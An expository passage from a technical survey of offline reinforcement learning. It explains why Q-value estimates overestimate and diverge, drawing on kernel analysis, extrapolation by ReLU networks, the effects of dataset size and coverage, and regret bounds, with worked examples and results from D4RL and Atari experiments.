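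| Updates | Prediction, γ = 0.9 | Target, γ = 0.9 | Prediction, γ = 0.99 | Target, γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 7.43 | 8.08 | 13.7 | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 35.0 | 35.2 | about 29,700 | about 32,100 |

With γ = 0.99, the prediction never stops growing, but with γ = 0.9 it settles at 40.5. There it matches the target and the training loss is zero, even though the true value is still 0. Q-values can therefore be stable and the loss can approach zero while the overestimate remains large.

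For a whole dataset, let X be the list of recorded state-action pairs. Let X* be the list of pairs that appear in the targets, each made up of a recorded next state and the action that the policy would take there. If u is the list of differences between predictions and targets, Yue and colleagues show that a small update changes it to

u_new = (I + ηA)u, with A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

where I is the identity matrix. An entry of G(X*, X) measures how far training on one transition moves the estimate inside another transition's target. In the two-weight example, A is a single number, −0.02 for γ = 0.9 and 0.079 for γ = 0.99.

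With many transitions, the eigenvalues of A replace that number. An eigenvector is a pattern of differences across the dataset that each update multiplies by 1 + ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. The patterns all shrink if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, but a single eigenvalue with a positive real part causes divergence, and its pattern eventually dominates the others. Yue and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue, which they call the self-excite eigenvalue measure (SEEM), as a warning sign of divergence.

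Two transitions can also make each other's errors grow, even if neither would diverge on its own. Suppose an update on either transition leaves that transition's target unchanged but moves the other's target 1.2 times as far as it moves the prediction being trained. Then A has −1 on the diagonal and 1.2 off it, so its eigenvalues are −2.2 and 0.2. Because of the positive eigenvalue, the gaps grow if both predictions are equally far below their targets.

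The matrix also makes sense of an older observation, the "deadly triad": value estimates can diverge when a method combines off-policy data, function approximation and bootstrapping. Removing any one of these removes the danger in A:

- If the policy stays close to the recorded behaviour, X* is almost the same as X. A is then roughly (γ − 1)G(X, X), which has no positive eigenvalues.
- If a table replaces the network, training on recorded pairs does not move the estimates for unrecorded ones.
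- If there is no bootstrapping, the targets stay fixed and only −G(X, X) remains. Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AdamO*, give the missing feedback term as the reason why this kind of collapse is much less common in supervised learning.

### Testing the predictions

Yue and colleagues tested the theory in 2023, mainly with TD3 on D4RL datasets. They replaced the usual slow-moving target network with a plain copy of the current critic. When they varied γ, the runs with a positive SEEM were the ones whose estimates eventually passed one million. Within a run, the estimates stayed stable until SEEM rose to a large positive value, and then they grew rapidly.

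The most precise test used a toy task in which an agent moves around a plane in steps of 0.01, with eight possible actions. All rewards were 0, so any estimate other than 0 was an error. The dataset held 100 random state-action pairs, and the critic was a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent. For this case, the theory predicts that the reciprocal of the error falls in a straight line. The researchers fitted a line to steps 450–500, which would reach zero at step 605. When training continued, the estimates and weights stopped being valid numbers at that step. On the fitted line, the error is about 4.5 at step 450, 6.7 at step 500 and 20 at step 570, so most of the growth happens in the last few dozen steps.

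Q-values grow faster than exponentially because the kernel grows too. If the biases are negligible, multiplying all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network by c multiplies its output by c^L and its kernel by c^(2L−2). Higher Q-values require larger weights, which strengthen the feedback. Yue and colleagues checked this scaling by multiplying the weights of a three-layer critic from a diverging run by five. The output grew by a factor of 124.99 and the kernel by 624.99, compared with the predicted 125 and 625.

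Most practitioners train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update so that its length depends little on the size of the gradient. The weights of a diverging critic then grow in proportion to the training time, t, and its Q-values grow as t^L, where L is the number of layers. The estimates therefore climb steadily instead of blowing up at a particular step. Three-layer critics on D4RL showed cubic growth, which means an eightfold rise each time the training time doubles.

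In the diverging runs, the policy's actions also moved to the edge of the allowed range. Their length was close to the maximum, while the recorded actions were clearly shorter. This helps explain why the calculation works, since it assumes that the chosen actions stop changing, as they do once they are stuck at the limit.

### Straight lines beyond the data

The way common networks extrapolate pulls actions towards the edge of their allowed range. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network computes a linear function. As an action moves away from the data in a fixed direction, it eventually passes the last point where a unit switches, and from there the output follows a straight line. If the estimate is rising at that point, it keeps rising until the action reaches its limit.

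When estimates follow a straight line, a slight change in its slope barely affects those near the data but has a large effect on those far away. Yue and colleagues prove that in a two-layer ReLU network the kernel between an input x and a multiple of it, λx, grows in proportion to λ. In one example with 10,000 hidden units, a change in the output at the point (0.1, 0.2) came with a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4). Here the influence of training on a point increased with distance, although one would expect it to be strongest nearby.

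The danger of an unseen action therefore depends on where it lies relative to the convex hull of the recorded actions, which contains every weighted average of them. If the recorded forces on a joint are 0 and 0.2, the hull is the interval from 0 to 0.2. Estimating the value of a force of 0.1 then requires interpolation, while a force of 0.9 requires extrapolation.

In *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) compared the two cases in a one-dimensional task. The agent moved along a line from −10 to 10 by up to 1 per step, with higher rewards closer to 10. For datasets of various shapes, the errors tended to be low inside the convex hull of the recorded state-action pairs and just outside it. Li and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the estimate for an unseen pair can differ from the estimate for the nearest recorded pair. The limit increases with the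 distance between the two pairs. The proof relies on kernel assumptions, and the limit is useful only if the estimate for the recorded pair is accurate.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) applied the distinction to the actions in D4RL. The researchers trained a critic whose targets used only the next actions recorded in the data, then trained a policy to maximise that critic. They compared the average length of the policy's actions with the average length of those in the dataset, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

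| Dataset | Recorded actions | Actions with the highest estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| hopper-medium | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| pen-cloned | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-ultra-diverse | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The targets contained no unseen actions, so self-excitation through such actions can't explain these results. Extrapolation and maximisation were enough to send the policy to the edge. Adding layer normalisation, which Yue and colleagues recommend to counter divergence, left the lengths almost unchanged.

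The lengths are indirect evidence of overestimation, because full force can be the right choice and an action near the limit can still lie inside the hull. But the paper also describes a network fitted to a known function using only points within 0.5 of the centre. Outside that circle, the network's values were far too high.

### Unseen actions or faulty generalisation?

Kumar and colleagues attribute the failure to unseen actions. The critic's estimates for these actions are unreliable, but the training targets still use them, which spreads the errors. Yue and colleagues attribute the failure to the network, which links its value estimates for recorded actions too strongly to those for distant actions.

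With γ = 0.9, the two-weight critic's estimate for the unseen action a = 1 settles at 45. If the dataset included that action, its target would be 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the Bellman error there is 4.5. Dividing 4.5 by 1 − γ gives 45, the entire error. Kumar and colleagues' recursion therefore gives the total error once the Bellman error at the unseen action is known, and the kernel describes how training on the recorded action created that Bellman error.

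Both explanations imply that keeping the policy close to the data should help. Yue and colleagues did lower SEEM by adding a behavioural-cloning term to the policy's training. Both explanations can also explain why Kumar and colleagues found in 2019 that ordinary methods often did well on data from a random policy. Such data leave few actions unseen and put recorded actions close to whatever the policy chooses.

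Unseen actions in the targets do not seem sufficient to cause divergence, because changing how the network generalises can prevent it even when the targets still use those actions. Yue and colleagues found that normalising the critic's layers kept the Q-values stable without any constraint on the policy. *Offline-to-online Reinforcement Learning for Image-based Grasping with Scarce Demonstrations* (2024) reports a similar result on a real robot, where a penalty that weakened the kernel's links between different state-action pairs kept the Q-values reasonable even without a target network.

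The evidence therefore favours the network's generalisation as the deciding factor in divergence, although it needs unseen actions to do harm. The evidence is less one-sided for overestimation in general. A critic can be stable and still give its highest scores to actions at the edge of the range, as the 2025 action lengths suggest, so preventing endless growth does not by itself correct the ranking of the actions.

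### Limits of the kernel theory

The theory of Yue and colleagues applies late in training, when the chosen actions and the direction of the kernel have stopped changing. They saw this happen in all the D4RL locomotion and maze tasks they examined but could not explain why. The proofs also assume an infinitesimally small learning rate and omit the slow-moving target network that most algorithms use. The analysis doesn't extend to online learning, where new transitions keep changing the kernel.

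Even as a warning sign, SEEM can miss a rise in Q-values. In one maze run, the Q-values rose while the raw eigenvalue stayed low, and the eigenvalue reflected the rise only after the researchers normalised the kernel.

Kernel theory generally rests on strong assumptions. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes a two-layer ReLU network, infinite width and an infinitesimal learning rate in its proof, and acknowledges that some advanced architectures do not meet these assumptions. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) describes the usual assumptions as inconsistent with common reinforcement learning training. Yue and colleagues used networks of ordinary width, so their argument depends on the stability they observed, not on the infinite-width theorems.

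Qiao and colleagues object that earlier work relied mainly on plain gradient descent and overlooked the running averages of past gradients that Adam keeps. Yue and colleagues do derive a result for Adam, but they assume that the gradient already points along the weights. When Adam's averages are included, each error depends on the previous two, and a larger matrix replaces I + ηA. Training is stable if and only if the spectral radius of that matrix, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1.

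Qiao and colleagues checked this condition with TD3+BC, a version of TD3 with a behavioural-cloning term. On walker2d-medium-expert, the radius stayed below 1 and the critic's loss remained bounded. On pen-human, a set of human demonstrations, the radius rose above 1 and the loss exploded. Their analysis is only local, because it treats the kernel, the chosen actions and Adam's scaling factors as fixed.

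Neither condition determines how large a finite overestimate will be. The two-weight critic with γ = 0.9 has a negative eigenvalue and still ends up 40.5 too high.

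## Why do overestimates rise when the dataset gets smaller?

Whether more data reduces an overestimate depends on what the new transitions contain. The two-weight critic with γ = 0.9 learned from a single transition with action 0.1 and overestimated that action's value by 40.5. Adding a thousand copies of that transition would not change the estimate. Adding one transition with action 1, the action with the highest estimated value, would bring every estimate to the true value of 0.

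Studies of dataset size usually keep the behaviour policy fixed and remove part of the data at random. The smaller dataset has fewer records of each common action, which makes the value estimates noisier. It also loses some rare actions, which leaves their estimates without a target. Both effects inflate the highest estimate, but they vary with dataset size in different ways.

### Noisy actions and missing actions

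Suppose a state has ten actions, all worth 0, and each record contains a normally distributed reward with a variance of 1. With n records per action, the average for each action has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Because of the maximisation bias, the highest of the ten averages is about 1.54/√n above the true value. This overestimate is 0.15 with 100 records per action and 0.77 with four, and halving it takes four times as much data.

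If every state in an endless chain offers the same choice among ten actions, and all ten lead to the same next state, bootstrapping multiplies the overestimate by the accumulation factor 1/(1 − γ).

| Records per action in each state | Overestimate from one choice | Overestimate along the chain, γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.54 | 154 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 77 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 1.5 |

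Suppose the behaviour policy takes one of the actions only 1% of the time. The probability that this action is missing from 100 samples of the state is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With 1,000 samples, it is about 0.00004. Across 1,000 such states, the action would be missing from about 366 in the smaller dataset and probably from none in the larger one.

No formula gives the size of the error for a missing action, because its estimate is whatever the network produces. An action that the behaviour policy never takes is missing at every dataset size. Once a rare action appears in the data, its error becomes ordinary noise, but that noise is still large. In 1,000 samples, the 1% action has about ten records, so its average has a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.03 for an action with the other 990 records. Rare actions therefore remain the most likely source of a large overestimate even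 once they appear in the data.

Whether a dataset is small depends on how many actions it has to cover. Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In their toy task, five agents each have three moves, so there are 3⁵ = 243 joint actions. They trained QMIX, a method that combines the agents' individual value estimates into a joint one, on 1,000 samples. Its estimates grew exponentially and passed the largest discounted return possible in the task, which shows that they were overestimates. But the dataset contained only samples with more than 80% of the maximum reward, so the lack of bad examples may have contributed as much as the small number of samples.

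### Why one large overestimate is enough

Even 11,000 records can be too few for choosing the best action in a problem that looks easy. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) describes a problem with one state and 1,000 actions, where every reward is 0 or 1. One action gives a reward of 1 99% of the time, and the dataset has 10,000 records of it. Each of the other 999 actions gives a reward of 1 only 1% of the time and has a single record.

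About ten of those single records will show a reward of 1, so each of those actions will have an average of 1. The good action's average is about 0.99, because its 10,000 records almost certainly include some zeros. A program that picks the highest average therefore has about a 99.996% chance of choosing a bad action. The chosen bad action has an estimated value of 1, but its true value is 0.01.

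Doubling the dataset in the same proportions would largely solve the problem. A bad action would then need two lucky records to average 1, which happens once in 10,000 cases. The chance that at least one of the 999 bad actions reaches that average is about 9.5%, and with three records each it falls to 0.1%. But if all the new records were of the good action, the program would still choose badly.

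The estimates for the other 989 or so bad actions are slightly too low, and this does no harm. Buckman and colleagues express the difference between overestimates and underestimates in a general bound on regret, the value lost by choosing the option with the highest estimate instead of the best one. Let f(x) be the true value of an option x and f̂(x) its estimate. Let x* be the truly best option and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. Then

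f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ inf ( [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] ) + sup ( f̂(x) − f(x) )

where inf and sup stand for the smallest and largest values over all options x. The parts are:

- f(x*) − f(x), the amount by which x is worse than the best option
- f(x) − f̂(x), the amount by which the estimate for x is too low
- sup ( f̂(x) − f(x) ), the largest overestimate of any option.

The proof is short. For any x, the regret equals

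[f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]

The difference f̂(x) − f̂(x̂) cannot be positive, because x̂ has the highest estimate. The overestimate of x̂ cannot exceed the largest overestimate. The resulting limit holds for every x, including the x that makes it lowest.

In the earlier example, the three actions had true values of 8, 6 and 5 and estimates of 7.9, 4.5 and 9.5. The policy chose a₃, which had the largest overestimate (4.5), and lost 3. Setting x = a₁ gives a limit of 0.1 + 4.5 = 4.6, and setting x = a₃ gives (3 − 4.5) + 4.5 = 3, which is exactly the loss. If the estimate for a₃ had been correct, the limit would have been 0.1, even if the estimate for a₂ had been a thousand too low.

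The data need to support a reasonable estimate for just one good option to keep the infimum small, but the supremum is small only if no option has a large overestimate.

### How the bound shrinks with more data

In offline reinforcement learning, each option is a complete policy. Buckman and colleagues apply the bound to methods that take the dataset at face value and pick the policy with the highest estimated return. They call these methods naive, and the group includes DQN with a fixed dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ,

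lost return ≤ inf ( [v* − v(π)] + μ(π) ) + sup μ(π)

Here v* is the return of the best policy and v(π) is the true return of policy π. The uncertainty μ(π) limits how far the dataset's estimate for π can be from the true return, in either direction. A few expert demonstrations can make the infimum small, because they leave little uncertainty about one good policy. The supremum is the largest uncertainty of any policy, so making it small requires data relevant to every policy.

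If the Q-values fit in a table and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a standard statistical inequality (Hoeffding's) gives the uncertainty of a single state-action pair:

u(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) × min( √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ), 1 )

N is the number of state-action pairs, and n is the number of records of the pair in question. A policy's uncertainty is the discounted sum of u over the states and actions it would visit. A policy that relies on rarely recorded pairs therefore has high uncertainty, and the supremum falls only as fast as those pairs gain records.

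A grid of 64 squares with four moves per square has N = 256 state-action pairs. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, u is 100, the largest possible discounted return, for a pair missing from the dataset. It is still 100 for a pair with four records, then falls to about 21 with 100 records and 2.1 with 10,000.

These limits are very loose. To guarantee an uncertainty below 10 for every policy, the dataset would need about 4.6 million records of each pair, because errors may add up over many steps. The formula is more useful for showing which data reduce the worst case than for predicting the size of an overestimate.

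A bound on the worst case doesn't show that the worst case is common. Buckman and colleagues argue that it often is, because most tasks have enormous numbers of bad policies and few good ones. The values of most policies are uncertain, so the dataset is likely to make some policies look better than they are, and the one with the highest estimate is probably bad. This argument is plausible but informal. Even the small grid has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ deterministic policies, but their value estimates aren't independent, because they all depend on the same 256 state-action pairs. An overrated policy may also differ from a good one in only a few states.

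### The gridworld test

The same paper tested the effect of dataset size on an 8 × 8 grid with γ = 0.99. Each move went in a random direction with probability 0.2, and each state-action pair had its own fixed probability of giving a reward of 1. The behaviour policy acted optimally half the time and at random the other half. Datasets ranged from 1 to 200,000 samples, and the results were averages over 1,000 trials.

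The naive method planned with the recorded frequencies as if they were exact. When a state-action pair had no record, the program gave it a random reward between 0 and 1 and random transition probabilities. These random rewards average 0.5, while the true rewards average 0.75, so missing pairs did not generally look better than recorded ones. But a planner searching for the best policy can still favor the missing pairs whose random values happened to be favorable.

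The results followed the predicted pattern. The naive method did poorly with little data and approached the best possible return as the dataset grew. The quality of the behaviour policy still limited imitation. A version that lowered estimates in proportion to their uncertainty did best overall, and its penalty shrank as data was added. Another version, which penalised any departure from the recorded behaviour, stayed below the best possible return because its penalty did not shrink.

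The experiment used no neural network, so a lack of samples alone can produce the effect of dataset size on return. Enough data could also remove the effect in this task, because the behaviour policy took every action at least 12.5% of the time in every state it visited. But Buckman and colleagues reported performance, not the gap between estimated and true values, so the claim that overestimates caused the poor results is an inference from the bound.

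### Broken chains of transitions

With bootstrapping, removing one transition can affect the value estimates for other transitions. The target for a move from state s to state s' depends on the estimate for s'. If the next transition of the episode is missing, the action taken in s' has no target of its own.

An example adapted from a proof by Gulcehre and colleagues shows how much one such transition can matter. The critic has a single weight, w, and estimates a state's value as w times a number that describes the state. That number is 1 for s and 1.2 for s'. All rewards are 0, and the move out of s' ends the episode, so the correct value of w is 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and w starts above 0.

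For the move from s to s', the prediction is w and the target is 0.9 × 1.2w = 1.08w. The target is always higher than the prediction, so every update raises both, a loop called self-excitation. With a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 0.8% per update and is about 2,900 times as large after 1,000 updates. Adding more copies of the same move to the dataset would not stop the growth.

Training on the transition out of s' would stop this growth. The transition's target is 0 and its prediction is 1.2w, so each update lowers w by 14.4%. When the dataset contains both transitions, w shrinks by 13.6% per pass and the estimates converge to the correct value.

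On a tiled floor, another episode may cross the same tile and replace a lost transition. In continuous tasks, episodes almost never visit exactly the same state twice, so the network has to rely on similar states. The remaining transition in s' may also help less than in the example, because it provides a target only for the recorded action, and the policy may prefer a different action.

### Repeated updates on few data

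Training normally lasts for a fixed number of updates regardless of dataset size, so each transition in a smaller dataset is used more often. In the Atari test by Agarwal and colleagues, every agent received 62.5 million updates of 32 transitions each. Each transition was therefore used 40 times on average with the full dataset of 50 million, and 4,000 times with 1% of it.

Kumar (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets*, tested how sample size and repetition affect learning on small problems whose exact solutions he could compute, such as gridworlds and a simplified pendulum. In one test, he saved the sequence of Q-functions from a training run, then refitted each step of the sequence with different amounts of data. With fewer samples, the networks had a much larger Bellman error on the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits.

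In related tests, fewer samples also led to slower learning and lower final returns. An intermediate number of updates per sample worked best, and too many lowered the return. When Kumar stopped each round of fitting at the best moment, chosen with information that a real learner would not have, returns improved only modestly. Large networks did better than small ones despite the overfitting.

In these experiments, the learner collected data with its current policy, which kept unseen actions from confounding the result. The results are therefore evidence about overfitting in Q-learning, not about offline training as a whole. The experiments measured Bellman errors and returns, either of which can get worse without overestimation.

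Maximisation again turns overfitting into overestimation. A network that has memorised a few lucky outcomes gives high estimates to the actions that led to them, and the policy then prefers those actions. More updates also bring the policy closer to the one that looks best on the available data. Buckman and colleagues suggest that this is why online agents do badly when they make many updates per new transition. The replay buffer is in effect a fixed dataset between additions.

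### Reduced Atari and D4RL datasets

The clearest tests of dataset size with neural networks and larger tasks come from 2020 and 2023. Agarwal and colleagues randomly sampled whole trajectories from a DQN agent's Atari training history, keeping 50%, 20%, 10% or 1% of the data. They used these subsets from five games to train QR-DQN and random ensemble mixture (REM), which trains random weighted averages of many value estimates.

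Scores tended to rise with the amount of data. With 10% or more, both methods roughly matched the fully trained DQN agent on most of the five games. With 1%, which is 500,000 transitions, their performance collapsed. Agarwal and colleagues also saw the training loss diverge at 1%, which suggests runaway value estimates, but they did not compare the estimates with actual returns.

Given the 10% result, the small size of the dataset is unlikely to be the main reason standard algorithms failed in the 2019 Atari benchmark by Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues. Those algorithms trained on 10 million transitions from one policy and failed to match that policy. Agarwal and colleagues' 10% subsets had only 5 million transitions, but these came from many successive policies, and training on them mostly went well. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies differed in their games and training.

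Yue and colleagues randomly removed individual transitions, rather than whole trajectories, from nine D4RL datasets (the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d), keeping 50%, 10% or 1% of each. They trained every algorithm on the same subsets, with ten random seeds.

On the full data, the leading methods total over 810 points, or more than 90 per task. At 10% of the data, all the popular algorithms that Yue and colleagues tested dropped sharply. At 1%, they totaled only about 50 to 150 points, or 6 to 17 per task. TD3+BC totaled about 70, and Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimates for actions outside the data, totaled about 50.

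Value estimates diverged in every algorithm, including those designed to stay close to the data or to estimate values cautiously. Because the true returns in these tasks are limited, divergence is stronger evidence of overestimation than a low score, but it doesn't show how large the overestimate is at each dataset size. Adding layer normalisation to the critic raised the low scores considerably, so having so little data did not make them unavoidable.

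### Cutting by trajectory or by transition

The two experiments used the same percentages, but the percentages mean different things.

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | five Atari games | nine D4RL locomotion datasets |
| Unit removed | whole trajectories | single transitions |
| Transitions left at 1% | 500,000 | 10,000 from a dataset of one million |
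| Transitions at 1% whose successor is also left | nearly all | about 1 in 100 |
| Result at 10% | close to fully trained DQN on most games | sharp drop in total score |
| Result at 1% | collapse in score | total of about 50–150 points |
| Evidence on value estimates | training loss diverged at 1% | estimates diverged in every algorithm |

1% of the Atari data contains 50 times as many transitions as 1% of a typical D4RL dataset. Atari screens are also more complex than the joint positions of a simulated body, so neither percentages nor transition counts give a fair comparison.

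Removing individual transitions breaks the sequences through which reward information passes backwards. If each transition has a 1% chance of being kept, only about 100 of every 10,000 kept transitions still have the next step of their episode in the dataset. Yue and colleagues argue that this is why complete trajectories help suppress divergence. Benchmarks made of complete trajectories may therefore make algorithms look more stable than they would be on incomplete medical records or recommendation histories.

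At equal dataset size, removing whole trajectories preserves more of the chains than removing single transitions, but less diversity. A HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 steps, so 10,000 transitions make up ten complete episodes. The same number of single transitions would come from nearly all of the original 1,000 episodes and would probably include a wider range of situations. The two studies can't show whether diversity or intact chains matter more, because they used different tasks and algorithms.

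Agarwal and colleagues also reduced the data by date, training agents on only the first 20 million frames of each DQN agent's history, the same amount as in the random 10% subsets. These frames came only from policies early in training. The offline agents beat the best of those policies on most games, but that policy was much weaker than the fully trained DQN agent.

### Measured overestimation with less data

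Gulcehre and colleagues (2021) measured how overestimation changes with dataset size, using subsets of the data for nine Atari games. They compared Double DQN with behaviour value estimation (BVE), whose target is

y = r + γ Q(s', a')

where a' is the action that the behaviour policy actually took next. BVE does not maximise during training. It maximises once, when the finished policy acts. The two methods perform about equally well on the full datasets.

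After training, the researchers ran each policy for 100 episodes and compared its value estimates with the discounted return G that followed. Their error measure is the average of

max( Q(s, a) − G(s), 0 )²

so it ignores estimates that are too low. They reported the median across the games.

Double DQN's overestimation became severe as the datasets shrank. BVE overestimated much less at every dataset size. Adding a penalty that ranks recorded actions above others reduced Double DQN's overestimation, but its error still grew by many orders of magnitude when data were scarce.

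Squaring exaggerates the increase, since a 10,000-fold rise in the squared error corresponds to overestimates about 100 times as large. The measure also stays above zero in a random environment even with a perfect critic, averaging σ²/2 if the returns vary symmetrically around a correct estimate with a standard deviation of σ. Neither effect is enough to explain an increase of many orders of magnitude.

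BVE and Double DQN learned from the same small datasets, but only Double DQN produced extreme values. The cause was therefore the combination of little data and repeated maximisation, not the shortage of data alone. BVE also scored considerably higher than Double DQN on the smaller subsets. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest overestimation as the likely reason, and their evidence is more convincing than low scores alone because they measured both value estimates and scores on the same games.

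They also conclude that missing actions matter more than noise in this setting, because Double DQN overestimated severely even though it protects against the maximisation bias. The conclusion is reasonable, though Double DQN doesn't remove that bias completely. The network that scores the action is an older copy of the one that chooses it, so the two are likely to share errors.

### Where more data did not help

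Collecting more data from a behaviour policy does little to reduce overestimation if the policy almost never takes the actions that the critic overrates. For example, in an experiment first published in 2019, Kumar and colleagues trained SAC on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million samples of expert HalfCheetah data. Kumar reports that the gap between large positive Q-values and negative returns persisted as the dataset grew, and concludes that the main cause was unseen actions rather than statistical error.

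Large datasets can also be inadequate when the environment is very varied. Gulcehre and colleagues collected up to 300 million transitions for tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The data came from the whole training history of R2D2, an agent with a memory. R2D2 did poorly when trained offline on these data, while BVE did better. Gulcehre and colleagues blame poor coverage, which they consider hard to avoid in such environments even with billions of transitions. They reported returns at only one dataset size, so we can't tell from this test whether more data would have helped.

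The largest test of dataset size came in 2025, when Park and colleagues trained offline agents on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions for four difficult simulated robot tasks. The tasks were moving eight cubes, solving two different button puzzles and guiding a humanoid body through a giant maze. Scripted policies produced the data by moving cubes at random, pressing random buttons or wandering through the maze.

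The researchers tried to rule out the usual explanations for failure. They gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and removed goals that might require generalising beyond the data. To check coverage, they confirmed that the algorithms could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts.

They tested four methods:

- SAC+BC, a version of SAC with a behavioural-cloning term
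- implicit Q-learning (IQL), which uses only recorded actions in its value targets
- contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which learns values without bootstrapping
- flow behavioural cloning, which imitates the data.

None of them solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all of them failed completely on the eight-cube task. Success rates often stopped rising well below 100% as the data grew. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, improved some results but did not solve the problem. Changing the learning rate, batch size or number of updates did not help much either.

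Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks for the failures of IQL and behavioural cloning. In longer tasks, errors accumulate, as they found in the combination lock, and the right action becomes a more complicated function of the state and the distant goal. Overestimating missing actions in the targets cannot explain either failure, because IQL's targets do not use such actions and behavioural cloning learns no values.

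Two results suggest that accumulated errors matter here too. CRL, whose errors do not accumulate through bootstrapping, had a much higher success rate than the other methods in the giant maze. Using targets that span several recorded steps also improved results substantially with the same data and the original network size. Park and colleagues measured success rates in these tests, so the results do not show whether accumulated errors made the values too high or inaccurate in other ways.

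## Why can a large dataset still fail when its actions are all alike?

Suppose an expert steers the robot and always moves it east from the tile three steps west of the dock. A million visits to that tile produce a million records of moving east and none of moving north, south or west. Because the floor is deterministic, every record after the first adds nothing new.

The true Q-values are 8.1 for moving east and 7.29 for moving north. If the network values east correctly but overestimates north by more than 0.81, the trained policy may go north. The robot then bumps into the wall, stays on the same tile and makes the same choice again. It never reaches the dock, so its return is 0, even though the dataset contains a million demonstrations of the right move.

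A little randomness in the expert's behaviour would change this. If the expert picked a random move 1% of the time, a million visits would include about 2,500 records of each of the other three moves.

The 2019 SAC runs by Kumar and colleagues on expert HalfCheetah data are a neural-network version of this example. Adding samples fixed neither the negative returns nor the very large Q-values. HalfCheetah rewards forward movement, so a body that stood still would have done better. The exact overestimate is unknown because Q-values are discounted and returns are not, but it is hard to explain such high Q-values without overestimation when the policy loses reward.

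The test varied only dataset size. It shows that more of the same data did not help, not that more varied data would have.

### Measuring coverage

Theorists use a concentrability coefficient to measure how far a set of policies can stray from the data. In the version that Kumar and colleagues use, Π is the set of policies that the algorithm may use in its targets, and μ(s) is the share of the data in state s. For each number of steps k, c(k) is a number large enough that

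P(state s after k steps) ≤ c(k) μ(s)

for every state s and every sequence of k policies from Π. The coefficient is a weighted average of these numbers:

C(Π) = (1 − γ)² Σ k γᵏ⁻¹ c(k)

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The weights add up to 1, so if c(k) is 200 for every k, C(Π) is also 200. The smallest possible value is 1, which occurs when one policy produced the data and Π contains only that policy. The coefficient can be infinite if some policy in Π reaches states that the data do not contain.

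Kumar and colleagues prove that, as training continues, the gap between the policy's value and the best possible value is on average at most

γ/(1 − γ)² × [ C(Π) E[max δ(s, a)] + α(Π)(1 − γ)/γ ]

Here δ(s, a) is an upper bound on the Bellman error, which is how far the network's predictions are from its own targets. The average E is over recorded states, but the maximum is over the policies in Π, so the actions come from those policies, not from the data. The constant α(Π) measures what is lost if Π excludes the best policy.

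With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 9,900. If the average Bellman error is 0.001 and α(Π) is 0, the bound is 9.9 for C(Π) = 1 and 1,980 for C(Π) = 200. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so a bound of 1,980 guarantees nothing.

A dataset with only one action per state undermines the bound in two ways. Policies that take other actions can reach unrecorded states, which makes C(Π) infinite, and training never directly reduces δ for the unrecorded actions. Adding copies of the same transitions solves neither problem, because C(Π) depends on the proportions of the data, not its size.

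Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, worked out which proportions are safest if nothing is known about the policy. They used a related measure of mismatch,

Σ β(s, a)² / μ(s, a)

where β(s, a) is the share of its time that the policy spends on each state-action pair, and μ(s, a) is that pair's share of the data. The worst policy for a given dataset spends all its time on the rarest pair, which makes the sum 1 divided by that pair's share. The best defence is to make all shares equal. With 256 pairs, the worst case is then 256, whereas a dataset in which one pair has a share of one in a million has a worst case of a million.

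This is an argument for diverse data, but Santos and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to collect perfectly even data by running policies in the environment, and that bounds of this kind can be too loose to predict how an algorithm behaves.

### Is it enough to cover one good policy?

No realistic dataset covers every policy. A weaker requirement is that the data cover one good policy, π. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, measure this with

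C^π = max d^π(s, a) / (H μ(s, a))

where H is the number of steps in an episode and d^π(s, a) is the expected number of times that π visits the pair in one episode. For data from a single expert, the coefficient is 1 for the expert and infinite for any policy that ever takes an unrecorded action.

Expert data therefore fully meet the weaker requirement. But a method that simply maximises its estimates can still fail, because the regret bound of Buckman and colleagues also depends on the largest overestimate of any policy's value. Pessimistic methods, which lower uncertain estimates, are meant to work with partial coverage.

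Liu and colleagues show that even a careful method can need more than partial coverage. They assume that the learner's candidate value functions include the true one. They also assume Bellman completeness, which means that the learner's functions can represent the targets computed from any candidate. The learner can then narrow the candidates down to a small set, but it may still be unable to identify which policy is safe.

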